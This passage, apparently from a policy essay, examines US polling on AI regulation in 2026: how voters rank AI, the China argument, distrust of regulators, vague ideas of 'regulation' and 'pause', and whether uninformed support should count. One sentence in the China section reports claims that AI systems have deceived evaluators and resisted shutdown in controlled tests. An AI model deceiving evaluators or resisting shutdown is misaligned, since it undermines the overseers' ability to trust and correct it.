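Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) attributes the success of groups that favour regulation to the way they translated an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about lost jobs, children's safety and data centres, much as Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended. These groups also spent $44.4 million on the elections, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side, so it is hard to tell how much the message helped. Blocking a data centre because of its noise also doesn't make anyone test an AI system, and the company may build the same centre in the next county.

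### How high AI ranks among other issues

Support from people who rarely think about a subject may not last, or may not affect how they vote. Polls differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters in 2026, and much of the difference comes from how many issues each poll let people choose. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an NBC News poll from October, and Mills quotes Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, on a poll taken after the election. The table compares the figures from these two polls with others.

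| What people could choose | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One thing that drove their vote (after the election) | AI | 1% |
| The single most important issue (NBC, October) | AI data centres | 3% |
| Their top two issues (Jain, May–June) | AI | 6% |
| Five priorities for the president and Congress (Navigator Research, October) | AI | 21% |
| Any number of crucial or major factors in their vote (exit poll, November) | AI and data centres | 56% |

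The exit-poll figure comes from Ynet. A voter who answered honestly could be counted in only the last row if she disliked a nearby data centre but cared much more about food prices. The rows also differ in subject and date, so the table is not a precise scale.

News outlets drew opposite conclusions from figures like these. Reason argues that data centres mattered a great deal, since nobody would have called them the top issue in 2024, and that anger about them was partly about electricity bills. It concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centres too. The title of CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to the large majorities who opposed building a data centre in their community.

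AI is becoming more important to people, though. Navigator Research found that the share who put it among their top five priorities rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living (61%). Support for regulation rose by only six points over the same period. The year's events seem to have made people who already wanted rules care more about getting them.

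AI may remain a low priority for voters. In a discussion of Jain's poll, his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to change that. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls hadn't shown how strongly people would react to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened. The poll also found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

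### China and distrust of government

The usual argument against strict rules is that they would let China overtake the United States. The AI Policy Institute's voter survey, *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), presents both sides. Opponents say that premature rules would lose strategic ground to China and give up AI's benefits, such as letting small firms do what once took a large one. Supporters reply that AI systems have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that failures people can manage today would be intolerable in a system that ran critical infrastructure or defence.

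When pollsters make people choose, large majorities choose caution. The split was 73% to 23% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China.

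These questions make caution sound as if it has few drawbacks. Hardly anyone opposes developing AI "safely and responsibly", and none of the questions includes what China would do in the meantime. A harder question would be whether the United States should pause if China doesn't. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups raised this worry. People like them would count as supporters of regulation in every poll above, but they might oppose a law that bound only American companies.

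Many people also doubt that anyone would regulate AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Balara found little agreement among voters about who should regulate AI. When Navigator Research let people name up to three bodies they would trust to regulate it, 48% named independent experts, 33% a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and 21% AI companies. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list.

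This fits Roniger's result that people who expected regulation to work were more likely to support it. It also makes support fragile, because only a government can fine a company or forbid it to release a system, so any law that gives independent experts power will also put officials in charge of something. An opponent of the law could then ask voters whether they want the current Congress in charge, without having to argue that AI is safe.

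### What people mean by regulation

"Regulation" is so vague that people who want more of it can disagree about almost every actual rule. "Pause" is vague too. In Politico's poll, which offered only a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen to slow down if that had been an option, as CBS News found.

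In another example, 76% of respondents to Demand Progress' poll agreed that companies should be "required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Taken literally, this would prevent companies from releasing any AI agents, because there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, according to the UN's panel. Most of the 76% probably meant something more moderate, like "test carefully". A lawmaker who took them literally might find that few still agreed once people lost access to their chatbots.

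A rule can also work against one danger and be useless against another. Mills quotes Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, who thinks that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms from AI but would be inadequate for existential risk. Liability law makes a company pay after it has hurt somebody, and nobody would be alive to sue after an extinction. Persily mentioned testing before release and incident reporting as further safeguards. To see this difference, a voter needs to know which danger a rule is for but needs to understand little else.

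Pollsters could also test how firm the support is by naming specific drawbacks. Quinnipiac told people that safety standards might slow development, and 86% still supported the standards, but slower development is hardly a drawback to someone who thinks AI is moving too fast. A harder question would say that the chatbot they use would cost ten dollars more a month, or that a new cancer drug might arrive two years later. Jain's colleague Jerusalem Demsas made a similar point about universal basic income, which people may support without having decided whether they mean $15,000 a year or $50,000.

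### Whether uninformed support should count

Some people think politicians should give little weight to support like this, because voters who can't say how a danger arises can't tell whether a law would reduce it, and may be satisfied with one that does nothing. Such voters may also change their minds easily. Reason calls the opposition to data centres a "moral panic", and in Buchanan's focus groups some people apparently wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. The public seems to have some sympathy with the view that such support should count for little. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, Americans said on average that 57% of the focus in public policy debates should be on science and 42% on the public's values.

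The opposing argument is that people can reasonably support regulation without technical understanding, as they do with other dangers. Hardly anyone who wants the government to test medicines could explain how a drug trial works, and nobody expects them to study pharmacology before they vote. They know that a company profits from selling the drug, that they can't check it themselves and that a mistake could kill them. If the warnings about advanced AI are right, all three are true of it too. Persily cautioned against dismissing objections to data centres as irrational, and voters can judge for themselves what happens to their water and electricity bills. Social Europe describes European opinion as a "constructive mandate" and criticises a columnist for looking to treaties and elites to prevent a catastrophe without considering what the public could do.

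Leaving the question to well-informed people would also be a problem, because many of them work for AI companies. In Bryson Gillette's poll, people who worked in AI were the group most likely to support unrestricted development. Anyone who dismisses support for a law because it is uninformed must also dismiss uninformed opposition, including that of people who reject AI rules because they think a chatbot is a database.

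Both sides have a point, but about different questions. How much risk a country should accept in return for faster progress is a question of values, on which Martin's answer counts as much as an engineer's, and polls are reasonable evidence that most people want more caution. Whether licensing, incident reports or a pause would reduce the risk depends on how the harm would come about, and the 86% support for safety standards doesn't settle that. A politician who relies on polls for the first question still needs to ask people who understand the mechanisms about the second, including some who don't think the catastrophe will happen.
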